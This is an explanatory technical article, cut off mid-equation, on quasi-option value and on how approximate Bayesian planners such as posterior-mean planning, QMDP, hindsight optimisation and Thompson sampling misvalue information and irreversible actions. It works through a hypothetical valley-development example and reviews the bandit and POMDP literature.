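# How Thompson sampling and other tractable Bayesian approximations misvalue information and reversibility

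## What is quasi-option value, and how would an exact Bayesian planner count it?

Some decisions can't be undone, and they often have to be made before anyone knows how things will turn out. A government might flood a valley for a reservoir, or a company might build a plant that has no second use. Delaying such a decision can be worth something even if the project looks good on average, because whoever decides later may know more. Environmental economists worked out the size of this benefit in the 1970s and called it quasi-option value. The same quantity can also be derived in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from experience which actions earn reward. An agent that plans exactly by Bayes' rule, the probability rule for updating beliefs on evidence, includes its future learning in the plan. It therefore waits when waiting has the higher expected value, without any special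 instruction to be careful.

Hardly any working agent plans exactly, because the calculation grows too fast, so agents use approximations. The best known is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one guess about the world at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as if it were true. Approximations differ in what they assume the agent will know later, and a wrong assumption can make the agent misvalue information, the freedom to change course, or both. Measuring the error requires a correct answer for comparison, which is easiest to get for a very small problem.

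### The valley

The owner of a hypothetical valley can develop it or leave it alone. Development is irreversible, meaning that it removes some of the choices available before (here, all of them). It yields a single, final payoff of either +10 or −10, and the owner puts the probability of +10 at 0.6. Leaving the valley alone yields nothing. The owner discounts payoffs by a factor of 0.9 per period, so a payoff two periods away counts for 0.81 of the same payoff today.

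At that discount rate, a stream of 1 per period forever is worth exactly 10 today, so we can also think of development as an irreversible gain or loss of 1 per period. The loss is an example of a trap, a state of lasting low value from which the agent cannot recover.

The valley example has two versions. In the news version, the owner learns after waiting one period whether development would pay +10 or −10. In the no-news version, the owner learns nothing by waiting, however long, but can commission a survey that costs 1, takes one period and reveals the payoff.

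Developing today is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 in both cases. A routine cost-benefit analysis would approve development on the basis of this positive value alone.

The value of not developing today depends on what the owner will be able to do, and will know, tomorrow. In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) gives three present values for it, one for each assumption about the owner's future options and knowledge. For the news version, they are as follows.

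- If the choice is now or never, leaving the valley alone means leaving it alone for good, and that is worth 0.
- If the owner can develop next period but will know no more than today, development still looks worth 2 when the time comes. Discounted, postponing is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.
- If the owner will know the truth by then, development goes ahead only in the good case. Postponing is worth 0.9 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0) = 5.4.

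Quasi-option value is the gap between the last two figures, 5.4 − 1.8 = 3.6. It is what someone who postpones the irreversible act gains by deciding later with better information rather than with today's. Traeger calls the gap between the first two figures, 1.8 − 0 = 1.8, the simple option value, which is the value of just having the project still available next period. His rule is to act now only if the net present value of acting exceeds the sum of these two values. For the valley, the net present value is 2 and the sum is 5.4, so the owner should wait.

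The 3.6 is the discounted expected loss that the owner avoids by learning. Without learning, an owner who postpones will develop next period regardless, and with probability 0.4 will lose 10. With learning, the owner skips that loss, which saves 0.9 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.6. But delaying a project worth 2 loses a tenth of its value, or 0.2. An owner who forgot about learning would count only the 0.2 and develop at once.

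Waiting is the best choice over a fairly wide range of numbers. With the other figures fixed, it stays best until the chance of +10 rises above 10/11 (about 0.91) or the discount factor falls below one third. An owner with a discount factor that low prefers a gamble worth 2 today to an informed decision tomorrow, which is consistent with Bayesian planning.

### Where the idea comes from, and a confusion of names

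The concept is credited to Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, 1974), Claude Henry (1974) and Michael Hanemann (*Information and the concept of option value*, 1989). Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict the irreversible activity to some extent. As Graham-Tomasi stresses in *Quasi-Option Value* (1993), they assumed risk neutrality, meaning that the owner of the valley maximises the average payoff. The "quasi" distinguishes the idea from Burton Weisbrod's older option value, which later research traced to risk aversion.

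A third notion, from investment theory, is Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's option value. It is the most an owner can earn when able to postpone and learn, minus the most they could earn from a now-or-never choice. For the valley, this is 5.4 − 2 = 3.4. Option value measures the net gain from being able to postpone, whereas quasi-option value measures the gain from learning for someone who has already postponed.

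Authors use the term "quasi-option value" inconsistently, so it helps to check whether a definition gives 3.6 or 3.4. OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a manual for policy appraisal, uses it for the gain from waiting over the better of developing now and preserving forever, which is 3.4. *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) traces the same slip in the research literature. Jon Conrad had equated quasi-option value with the expected value of information, and Hanemann then showed that the two are equal only if the owner preserves first. The condition matters because an owner who expected to learn nothing would develop for 2 rather than postpone for 1.8, and this 0.2 is the whole difference between 3.6 and 3.4.

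It is much less clear how large quasi-option value is in real cases. The OECD manual reports a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues in which it did justify more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. The manual also reports a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa. The compensation they wanted for committing now, and giving up a year of learning, was more than 75% of their average willingness to pay. The two studies concern different goods and use different methods, so they hardly support a general estimate.

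### The exact Bayesian plan

In their calculation, the economists treat the valley as a special case in which somebody has noticed that waiting brings information. A Bayesian planner doesn't need anyone to notice this if it has a complete description of what might be true and what each action would reveal.

The standard description of a possible world is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the rewards, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A hypothesis is one such process that might be the real one. In the valley example, there are two hypotheses, one in which development yields a reward of +10 and one in which it yields −10.

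The prior is the agent's probabilities over the hypotheses before it has observed anything, here 0.6 and 0.4. The posterior is its probabilities after what it has observed so far. Bayes' rule links them. If the agent holds probabilities $b(h)$, takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then observes $o$, its new probabilities are

$$b_o(h)=\frac{b(h)\,P(o\mid s,a,h)}{\sum_{h'}b(h')\,P(o\mid s,a,h')}.$$

To plan exactly, we treat those beliefs as part of the state. The state then includes both where the agent is and what it believes, and actions can change both. The result is a larger Markov decision process, called the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, and planning in it is called Bayes-adaptive planning. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) describes this process with the full history of observations in place of the posterior in the formula above, but the history matters to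 the planner only through what it implies about the hypotheses. A policy, a rule that picks an action in every state, is Bayes-optimal if it earns the highest expected return under the agent's prior, including what it earns while still learning.

The value of such a policy satisfies a Bellman equation, the standard recursive equation of dynamic programming:

$$V(s,b)=\max_a\Big[\,r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_o P(o\mid s,a,b)\;V(s_o,b_o)\Big].$$

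Here $r(s,a,b)$ is the immediate reward averaged over the hypotheses with weights $b$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the sum is over the agent's possible next observations. Each observation leads to a new state $s_o$ and a new posterior $b_o$, and the value on the right is the value of acting optimally starting from that state and posterior.

For the undeveloped valley in its news version, let $b$ be the probability that development pays +10. The equation shrinks to a choice between developing and waiting:

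$$V(b)=\max\{\,20b-10,\;\;0.9\,[\,b\,V(1)+(1-b)\,V(0)\,]\,\}.$$

An owner who is sure of the good case develops, so $V(1)=10$, and one who is sure of the bad case never does, so $V(0)=0$. At $b=0.6$, developing now is worth 2 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.4, so $V(0.6)=5.4$.

This is Traeger's figure for postponing with learning, and the equation contains no term for preservation, flexibility or option value. The 3.6 arises because the planner chooses the best response to each possible piece of news before averaging over the news. In the equation, the maximum is inside $V(s_o,b_o)$ and the average is outside it. Reversing the order, so that the owner has to pick one response for all cases, lowers the second branch to 1.8. An average of maxima can never be smaller than the maximum of the averages, which is why quasi-option value is never negative in Traeger's setting. A planner who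 solved the equation and then added 3.6 as a bonus for leaving the valley alone would therefore count the same benefit twice. The OECD manual similarly says that quasi-option value is not a component of total economic value but a reminder to decide rationally.

Economists had already written down much the same equation. In Graham-Tomasi's model, the joint state is a resource stock and a set of beliefs, and a planner chooses how much to extract while both evolve. An important difference is that information in his model arrives independently of what the planner does.

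### Partial news

Imperfect news shows how Bayes' rule works more clearly than perfect news, which moves the posterior straight to 0 or 1. Suppose waiting brings a single report that is right 90% of the time, and no further information. A favourable report comes with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 and raises the probability of the good case to 0.54/0.58, about 0.93. An unfavourable one lowers it to 0.06/0.42, about 0.14. The owner develops after a favourable report and abstains after an unfavourable one. This plan is worth 0.9 × (0.54 × 10 − 0.04 × 10) = 4.5, so waiting is still better than developing immediately, and the quasi-option value is now 2.7.

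If the report's accuracy is 60% or lower, the quasi-option value is zero. The report still changes the owner's beliefs, but even after an unfavourable report the good case is at least as likely as the bad one, so the owner can do no better than develop. Information has value to the planner only if some possible result would change what it does. Graham-Tomasi proves something similar for resource extraction, where the prospect of better information favours restraint only if some of the possible messages would be good news and others bad.

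His analysis also shows that the valley result does not always generalize. When a planner can extract any amount, rather than all or nothing, better information does not in general favour the more flexible choice, and his analysis has to restrict the payoffs to recover the result. The result holds in the valley because information can only raise the value of leaving it undeveloped, while the value of developing today stays at 2 regardless of what anyone would have learned.

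It may not be obvious which choice is more flexible. In the OECD manual's example of global warming, money spent on controlling emissions can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait, but some of the climate damage that occurs during the wait can't be undone, which is a reason to act now. A rule such as "prefer the reversible action" can't settle the choice until someone decides which irreversibility matters more. The Bellman equation treats both as ordinary consequences and weighs them by probability and size.

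### When the agent has to go and find out

In the no-news version, bare waiting is worth at most 1.8 if the owner will never survey: a project worth 2, one period late. Its quasi-option value is zero, because next period's beliefs equal today's. The survey changes the picture. The equation now has three branches, for developing, surveying and waiting:

$$V(b)=\max\{\,20b-10,\;\;-1+0.9\times 10b,\;\;0.9\,V(b)\,\}.$$

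At $b=0.6$, developing gives 2 and surveying gives −1 + 5.4 = 4.4. Waiting and then surveying gives 0.9 × 4.4 = 3.96, the value of the same plan discounted for the delay. So the exact planner surveys immediately. It would survey at any probability between 1/9 and 9/11, develop immediately above that range, and leave the valley undeveloped below it.

The survey beats postponement on today's beliefs by 4.4 − 1.8 = 2.6, which is the old 3.6 less the fee of 1.

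| Plan | News version | No-news version |
|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 2 | 2 |
| Never develop | 0 | 0 |
| Postpone, then decide on today's beliefs | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Wait for the news, then decide | 5.4 | not available |
| Survey, then decide | not available | 4.4 |
| Know the truth from the start | 6 | 6 |

The agent in the last row knows the truth from the start, so it develops at once in the good case and never in the bad one, earning 6 on average. Regret is the shortfall from what this agent earns. The Bayes-optimal owner has an expected regret of 0.6 in the news version and 1.6 in the no-news version, and the hasty developer has 4 in both. Even perfect planning leaves some regret, because it cannot make the information arrive sooner or reduce what the owner gives up to get it.

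Economists call the two versions exogenous and endogenous information. Attanasi and Montesano review the case where development itself produces the information, as in drilling for oil, where drilling deeper makes one more likely to learn whether the oil is there. An early result by Myrick Freeman assumed that any amount of development, however small, reveals everything. Full preservation is then never the best first step, because the planner should develop at least a sliver of the land to find out. Graham-Tomasi concedes that this kind of dependence undermines his results. For the exact planner, the two versions differ in one input, the probability $P(o\mid s,a,b)$ of observing something after a given action. If waiting is uninformative and surveying is informative under that probability, the planner surveys. If only development were informative, and the valley had to be developed entirely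 or not at all, the information would come too late to use, so the planner would compare 2 with 0 and develop.

Lidayan and colleagues give an example of the same reasoning without the irreversibility. A caterpillar hatches on a weed that offers a sure reward of 21. Moving to a neighbouring bush reduces its reward by 5, and the bush has a 10% chance of being the better source of food. If the caterpillar is patient enough, the Bayes-optimal plan is to explore the bush, stay if it is good, and otherwise return to the weed for good. The optimal agent must, in their phrase, "plan through its own learning". Exploring is worthwhile for the caterpillar because it can return to the weed, whereas a developer can't undo the development and so has to gather information first.

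### Why nobody solves the equation at scale

The valley example involved three beliefs (0.6, 0 and 1), but most problems involve many more. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (Arumugam and Singh, 2022) starts from the usual view that exact solution is intractable, which is why so much of the literature is about approximations.

The usual example is the Bernoulli bandit. An agent faces a row of slot machines, or "arms", each of which pays 1 with some fixed unknown probability and otherwise pays 0. It tries to earn as much as it can in a set number of pulls (the horizon). If every success probability is equally likely at the outset, the agent only needs to remember the number of wins and losses on each arm, so the belief state for a two-armed bandit is four numbers. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief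 Representation* (2025) uses a 40-pull version as a test task because the ideal beliefs are known, so researchers can check a trained network's internal representation against them.

Over 40 pulls of a two-armed bandit, there are $4^{40}$, or about $10^{24}$, possible sequences of choices and results, but only 135,751 different sets of counts. With $n$ arms and a horizon of $h$, the number of belief states is the binomial coefficient $\binom{h+2n}{2n}$.

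| Horizon | Two arms | Ten arms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,001 | 30 million |
| 40 | 135,751 | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 4.6 million | 3 × 10²² |
| 1,000 | 42 billion | 5 × 10⁴¹ |

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives the growth rate as $O(h^{2n})$ and calls the computation intractable. In *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015), the arms are treatments and the pulls are patients. A formula in that paper agrees with the counts above once we add the one imaginary success and one imaginary failure that its prior assigns to each treatment.

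With two arms, though, the exact Bayesian design can often be computed. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, lists its intractability among the myths of the subject. Published work had mostly given the impression that horizons much beyond 100 were out of reach. Using an efficient program of his own, he solved the two-armed problem on an ordinary computer for horizons of about 1,000 in a few minutes and about 4,000 in a few days. With 32 gigabytes of memory he reached a horizon of 4,440, which involves some 16 trillion belief states. The main obstacle is that the work grows as a power of the horizon, and that power rises with the number of arms. Doubling the horizon multiplies the work by about 16 with two arms and by about a million with ten.

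Bandits are also unusually easy problems. When there is discounting and no final period, John Gittins's method computes a separate index for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest index. This avoids the joint state space. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that the method does not extend to contextual bandits, where the best arm depends on circumstances that change between pulls, and that the contextual problem is provably intractable. In a general Markov decision process, the agent may have to learn where each action leads from each state. With ten states and two actions, there are 200 transition counts instead of four.

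And a bandit has no traps. A bad pull wastes one pull, and every arm is still there afterwards.

### What traps do to the difficulty

If the environment has no traps (mistakes the agent can't recover from), the difficulty comes largely from the size of the belief space, and it largely goes away when the agent is given a short, explicit list of hypotheses, each a small process written out in full. Posterior sampling (Thompson sampling applied to whole decision processes) then runs in time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. It is also asymptotically Bayes-optimal, meaning that as the agent's horizon lengthens, its shortfall from the Bayes-optimal return becomes a negligible share of that return. This is because the agent can recover from all the mistakes it makes early on.

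This guarantee fails when there are traps, because posterior sampling is almost certain to enter any trap eventually. Bayes-optimal planning with traps is NP-hard, even when the hypotheses form an explicit list and each is deterministic. This means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has an efficient algorithm and most researchers believe none exists. If they are right, no efficient algorithm can always find the optimal plan, or even guarantee a return closer to the optimum than an amount on the order of 1/N, where N is the number of hypotheses and returns range from 0 to 1.

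A construction based on 3-SAT shows where the difficulty comes from. 3-SAT is the classic hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of yes-or-no variables meets $m$ conditions at once, each of the form "x is yes, or y is no, or z is yes". In the construction, an agent fixes the variables one after another and cannot revise them. It has $m$ equally likely hypotheses, and under hypothesis $j$, only condition $j$ matters. If the agent's choices meet that condition, it ends up in a state with reward 1. Otherwise, it ends up in a trap with reward 0.

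The agent can see when it has met the condition that matters, but its remaining choices then make no difference. Until then it has only one course to follow, so its plan amounts to a single assignment, and its expected payoff is the share of the $m$ conditions that this assignment meets. If some assignment meets them all, the Bayes-optimal value is 1. Otherwise it is at most $1-1/m$. A planner that always got within less than $1/m$ of the optimum would solve 3-SAT.

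The difficulty here comes entirely from irreversibility. If the agent could start again, it could try one assignment after another, see which hypothesis was true, and set the variables to suit. With only one attempt, it has to find a plan that is safe under every hypothesis before it sees any evidence.

Much of learning theory leaves such cases out. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, observes that most known regret bounds either cover episodic problems, where the world resets at intervals, or assume an environment without traps. Her bound needs neither assumption, but the agent must be allowed to occasionally hand a decision to an outside advisor.

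These hardness results concern the worst case over all problems of a given size. They rule out an efficient method that is near-optimal on every problem with traps, but many individual problems are still easy to solve. The valley problem, for example, has a trap and two hypotheses, and its exact solution fits on one line.

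## What happens when a planner assumes it will learn nothing more, or everything at once?

Solving the exact equation takes a lot of computation because it branches on every possible observation. Two long-established shortcuts remove that branching. Posterior-mean planning assumes that the agent will learn nothing more, and a method called QMDP assumes that it will know the whole truth after its next step. For the valley, the first assumption sets quasi-option value to zero and the second sets it to 3.6, regardless of what the owner will actually learn.

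### Planning on today's beliefs

A posterior-mean planner picks the plan with the best average payoff under today's beliefs. Control theorists call such a plan open-loop because it fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. In a closed-loop plan, later actions depend on what the agent observes. Economists had already described the open-loop planner. It is the decision maker in Traeger's paper who can postpone the project but doesn't anticipate learning.

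In the news version, a planner that assumes it will learn nothing more compares developing now (2) with developing next period (1.8) and never developing (0), so it develops now. In the no-news version, it could also survey first. But an open-loop plan fixes the next action before the survey result arrives, so it would develop whatever the result. Surveying first is therefore worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, less than the 2 from developing now. This planner never gives up reward only to gain information. It earns 2 in both versions, while the exact planner earns 5.4 with news and 4.4 without.

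Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, write the open-loop value with $d$ steps left as

$$V^{OL}_d(b)=\max_a\big\{\,r(b,a)+\gamma\,V^{OL}_{d-1}(b_a)\,\big\},$$

where $b_a$ is the belief that the agent carries forward after action $a$ without looking at any observation. The sum over observations has gone, and this saves a great deal of work. With three actions and ten possible observations, a closed-loop plan over five steps has to cover about 24 million histories, against 243 for an open-loop plan.

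Laouar and colleagues define the value of information as the closed-loop value minus the open-loop value. In the version of the valley example with news, this difference is 3.4, the same as Dixit and Pindyck's option value. Attanasi and Montesano call it the waiting value. The 2026 planner ignores observations only where doing so reduces the closed-loop value by less than a chosen percentage. In the valley, ignoring the news would lose 63% of that value, so the planner would use the news at any lower threshold.

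A planner of this kind usually replans at every step with updated beliefs. This avoids much of the loss when the agent can change course, but the valley's owner cannot undo development. Suppose instead that the owner could undo it for free, that development paid +1 or −1 per period, and that the truth came out after one period. The planner would still develop at once, but it would stop on bad news. It would earn an average of 0.2 in the first period and 5.4 from later ones, for a total of 5.6, and no plan that starts from the same beliefs does better.

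As a result, the planner can earn more when its prospects are worse. If the owner in the news version puts the chance of +10 at 0.45 rather than 0.6, developing now looks like a loss, so the planner leaves the valley alone, hears the news, replans, and develops if the news is good. It earns 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05 on average, about twice what it earns at 0.6. The planner goes wrong only when the probability is between 0.5 and 10/11, where developing now looks profitable but waiting is better.

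Certainty-equivalent planning, a closely related method, replaces each unknown quantity with its average and plans as if the average were the truth. The two methods agree in the valley because both use only the average payoff there. They can differ when an unknown affects several steps. If a bridge is equally likely to be always safe or always fatal, an agent survives two crossings with probability 0.5. A certainty-equivalent planner gives each crossing a 0.5 chance of survival, so it calculates a probability of 0.25 for surviving both.

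### Assuming the truth will be out tomorrow

*Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) introduced QMDP for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent can't see the state directly and has to infer it from observations. The valley becomes a POMDP if we treat the true hypothesis as a hidden, unchanging part of the state.

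The method first solves each hypothesis separately, as if the agent knew it to be true. Let $Q_h(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally, in a world where hypothesis $h$ holds and the agent knows it. QMDP scores each action by the average

$$Q_{\text{QMDP}}(s,b,a)=\sum_h b(h)\,Q_h(s,a)$$

and takes the action with the highest score. The agent has to choose today's action without knowing $h$, but every later choice inside $Q_h$ is the right one for $h$. The valley's scores are as follows, next to the exact values of taking each action and then following the Bayes-optimal plan.

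| Action today | Development good (0.6) | Development bad (0.4) | QMDP score | Exact, news version | Exact, no-news version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop | 10 | −10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait | 9 | 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 3.96 |
| Survey | 8 | −1 | 4.4 | not available | 4.4 |

The 9 for waiting is the payoff of 10, discounted because it arrives one period later. In the news version, QMDP's assumption is true, so QMDP scores waiting correctly at 5.4, waits, and earns that amount.

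In the no-news version the scores are the same, so QMDP again chooses to wait. The owner learns nothing by waiting, so the scores don't change the next day, and the owner waits forever and earns 0. Surveying would have earned 4.4, and even the posterior-mean planner earns 2.

QMDP scores the survey correctly, but it scores waiting as if it provided the same knowledge for free. The formula omits the observation probabilities $P(o\mid s,a,h)$, so making an action more informative can't raise its score. QMDP therefore puts no value on gathering information, and the survey loses to waiting at any fee above zero. QMDP also overvalues reversibility, because it credits any action that leaves the choice open with the benefit of a revelation that may never come. If the owner had neither news nor a survey, waiting would be worth 1.8, and QMDP would overstate it by 3.6, the quasi-option value of perfect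 news. A penalty on development could slow the posterior-mean planner, but QMDP is already too slow to develop.

A higher chance of +10 doesn't help much. When that chance is 0.9, developing is worth 8, but QMDP values waiting at 8.1, so it waits. Because no new information arrives, it keeps waiting and earns nothing. It develops only when the chance of +10 exceeds 10/11.

Imperfect news causes a similar failure. Suppose no survey is available and waiting brings a single report that is right 80% of the time, with nothing further to come. The exact planner waits, develops if the report is favourable, and earns 3.6. QMDP also waits for the report, but a favourable one raises the probability of the good case only to 0.86. QMDP develops only above 10/11, so it keeps waiting for certainty and earns 0. It fails this way whenever the report's accuracy is below about 87%, while the exact planner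 waits for the report if its accuracy is at least about 62%.

### Why the score is an upper bound

QMDP's score for an action is never lower than the exact value. An agent that learned the true hypothesis after the first step could still follow the best plan that starts with that action, or switch to a better one. The plan therefore earns at most $Q_h(s,a)$ under each hypothesis $h$, and averaging over hypotheses preserves the inequality. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) uses the same comparison to measure regret.

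Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2008), in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, rank several such bounds by tightness. The loosest assumes that the agent knows the truth before its first action, and gives 6 for the valley. QMDP gives 5.4. The fast informed bound in effect reveals the state one period late, and is never looser than QMDP. In the no-news valley it is no tighter either, because the truth never changes and the previous period's state is still the current one.

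Overestimating the value of some actions more than others can lead a planner to rank them wrongly, even when every estimate is a valid upper bound. In the no-news version, QMDP values developing and surveying correctly but overvalues waiting by 1.44, so it chooses to wait. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the same structure. An agent is in one of two equally likely states and earns 1 for guessing correctly which one. It can also wait, which reveals nothing and has a 20% chance of moving it to the other state. The best plan is to guess at once, for an expected reward of 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.95, QMDP scores waiting at 0.95 and the fast informed bound scores it at 0.76, so both rank waiting above guessing.

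Krale and colleagues use these scores as starting points for SARSOP rather than acting on them directly. SARSOP is a solver that narrows the gap between an upper and a lower bound until it finds a nearly optimal plan, so an overestimate at the start wastes computing time but need not lead to a worse decision. Their tighter bounds cut the solving time for one small maintenance problem from 616 seconds to 106. They report little improvement over the fast informed bound when all the uncertainty is about the initial state, as it is in the valley example.

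The posterior-mean value is a lower bound and the QMDP value is an upper bound, so a planner can also use them together. *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (Kong and Indelman, 2026) proves that the exact value of each action lies between an open-loop value and a value that assumes full observability. If one action's lower bound exceeds every other action's upper bound, that action is optimal and the planner can stop. Otherwise, the planner puts real observations back into parts of the plan, which tightens the bounds.

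In the no-news valley, developing is worth exactly 2, surveying is worth between 0.8 and 4.4, and waiting is worth between 1.8 and 5.4, so the bounds don't show which option is best. Once the planner models the survey's result properly, it finds that surveying is worth exactly 4.4. If it also models one period of waiting as bringing no news, the upper bound on waiting falls to 4.86. Modeling a second such period lowers it to 4.37, which is below 4.4, so the planner can be sure that surveying is best.

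### Hindsight optimisation

Hindsight optimisation makes a stronger assumption than QMDP. It samples complete futures, including the outcome of every later chance event, finds the best plan for each one, and averages the results. *Efficient Parking Search using Shared Fleet Data* (2024), which applies the method to drivers looking for a space, describes it as swapping the order of minimising costs and taking expectations. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) explains that the estimated value is too high because a planner that sees chance events in advance can make better choices than one that sees them only as they happen.

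In the valley example, the only uncertainty is which hypothesis is true, so QMDP and hindsight optimisation produce the same table. They differ when some of the randomness can't be known in advance. Suppose instead that a fresh coin toss on the day of development decided the payoff, with a 0.6 chance of +10. The owner would learn nothing by waiting, so the best choice is to develop at once for an expected payoff of 2, and QMDP does this. Hindsight optimisation plans as if it could see the tosses in each possible future and develop on the first good day. This gives waiting a score of 8.4, so it would wait forever, even though nobody can identify a good day beforehand.

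Researchers often treat the two methods as one. *DESPOT* (2016), which presents a planner that searches over sampled scenarios, describes the bound from full observability as an approximate form of hindsight optimisation. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) uses the two names interchangeably. *Skill-informed Data-driven Haptic Nudges for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (2026) uses the name QMDP for a different rule, which samples one state from the belief and takes that state's best action. This is how Thompson sampling uses the table.

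### An early critique

*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) tries to predict when such planners fail. It defines an informative action as one that yields an observation but is never optimal when the agent knows the state. It proves that if the value of the information exceeds the cost of the action, QMDP and hindsight optimisation fall short of the optimum by at least the difference.

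Their first example is the tiger problem, a standard test. An agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it and one with a reward of 100. Listening costs 1 and, in their version, reveals where the tiger is. They conclude that QMDP would open a door at random and earn 50 on average, although listening first would earn 99.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the formula they give. QMDP scores listening at 99, because listening and then opening the right door yields 99 wherever the tiger is. It scores each door at 50, so it listens. The theorem is too broad as stated, because QMDP takes the action with the highest average value even if that action isn't best under any single hypothesis. But if the agent could also wait for free, waiting would score 100 and QMDP would never listen.

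The second example supports their argument better. A drone in the middle of a three-by-three grid looks for a car. Reaching the car earns a reward of 100, other sideways moves carry a penalty of 1, and climbing to see the whole grid carries a penalty of 2. If the car is equally likely to be in any of the eight outer cells, QMDP scores a sideways move at 96.5 and climbing at 96, because it calculates both values as if the car's position will be known after the first move. The sideways move, with its small penalty, takes the place of waiting without penalty. Arora and colleagues put the value of repeated hindsight planning at 34.125, compared with 96 for climbing first.

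### When information comes unasked

QMDP does well when information arrives regardless of what the agent does. Javdani and colleagues used it for a robot arm that helps a person reach an object without being told which one. The person keeps moving a joystick, so evidence about the goal keeps arriving. The usual method was to predict the goal before helping, and in a feeding task it helped only 31% of the time on average. QMDP could start immediately with movements that suited several goals, and users finished faster with less joystick input.

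An earlier paper on the same approach, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), says that the system "never tries to gather information" and counts this as an advantage. A robot that kept testing its user to learn their goal would probably be annoying.

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and Särkkä, 2025) is more critical. It notes that QMDP underpins many popular deep reinforcement learning methods for problems with hidden states and makes information gathering "incidental, rather than intentional". The paper compares two QMDP-based methods with two that avoid the approximation, all using the same system for tracking beliefs.

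On pendulum and cart-pole tasks with hidden velocities, where the agent has little need to seek information, the approximation did no evident harm. The other two tasks required a detour to gather information. In one, the agent could locate itself accurately only near a light that lay away from its goal. In the other, it could measure only the direction of the goal, so it had to manoeuvre to work out the distance. The QMDP-based methods struggled on the light task and failed to learn the direction task, while the other two methods learned both. Abdulsamad and colleagues nonetheless expect QMDP-based methods to scale better where the agent's actions don't affect how well it can estimate the state.

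## Why does Thompson sampling commit too early?

In the valley without news, a QMDP agent never develops, because it always expects to learn the truth next period. A Thompson sampling agent uses the same table of values but often develops before it knows enough, because it draws one hypothesis at random and acts as if it were true, rather than averaging over all of them.

William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for comparing two medical treatments. If the evidence so far gives treatment A a 70% chance of being better, then 70% of the next patients should get A and 30% should get B. *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) explains that this avoids permanently dropping a treatment that has looked worse only by chance. The method was therefore meant to keep options open. That works if treatment B is still available for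 the next patient after one patient gets A, but developing the valley removes the later choice.

### The algorithm

Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2018), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, start with the Bernoulli bandit. The agent repeats three steps.

1. For each arm, draw a success probability at random from the agent's current beliefs about that arm.
2. Pull the arm with the highest draw.
3. Observe the result and update the beliefs about that arm by Bayes' rule.

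In one of the tutorial's examples, an agent has tried two arms 1,000 times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third arm three times, with one success. Posterior-mean planning, called "greedy" in the tutorial, picks the first arm and will probably do so forever. Thompson sampling pulls each arm with the probability that it is the best one. If all success rates were equally likely at the outset, that probability is about 18% for the third arm and close to zero for the second. The agent therefore keeps testing the third arm and hardly ever pulls the second.

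In a decision process with states, an action also affects which choices come later, so the agent has to sample a model of the whole environment. The standard version, which Malcolm Strens introduced in 2000, is called posterior sampling for reinforcement learning. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one complete Markov decision process from its posterior and works out the best policy for it. It follows that policy until the episode ends, then updates its beliefs on everything it observed. The agent only has to solve one known process at a time, which is far easier than planning over all its possible future beliefs.

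*Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (Guo, Ho and Singh, 2025) places a probability distribution directly over the optimal action values. Each draw from that distribution is, in effect, one column of the valley's table.

### One draw in the valley

The agent draws the good hypothesis with probability 0.6 and develops the valley, because developing is best under that hypothesis. Otherwise it draws the bad hypothesis, under which waiting is best, and leaves the valley alone.

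The agent plans as if the hypothesis it drew were known to be true, which leaves it nothing to learn, so it places no value on waiting for information. It waits only when it draws the hypothesis in which development loses money. The survey is never the best action under either hypothesis, so the agent won't pay any fee for it.

In the news version, the owner develops immediately with probability 0.6, which is worth 2 on average. With probability 0.4, the owner waits and hears the news. After that, every draw matches the truth, so the owner decides correctly and earns 5.4 on average. The expected value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5.4 = 3.36, compared with 5.4 for the exact planner. The owner develops a bad valley with probability 0.24, which the exact planner never does.

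In the no-news version, the beliefs never change, so an owner who hasn't yet developed does so with probability 0.6 in every period. The probability of having developed after three periods is 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. The value of this behaviour satisfies

$$V = 0.6\times 2 + 0.4\times 0.9\,V,$$

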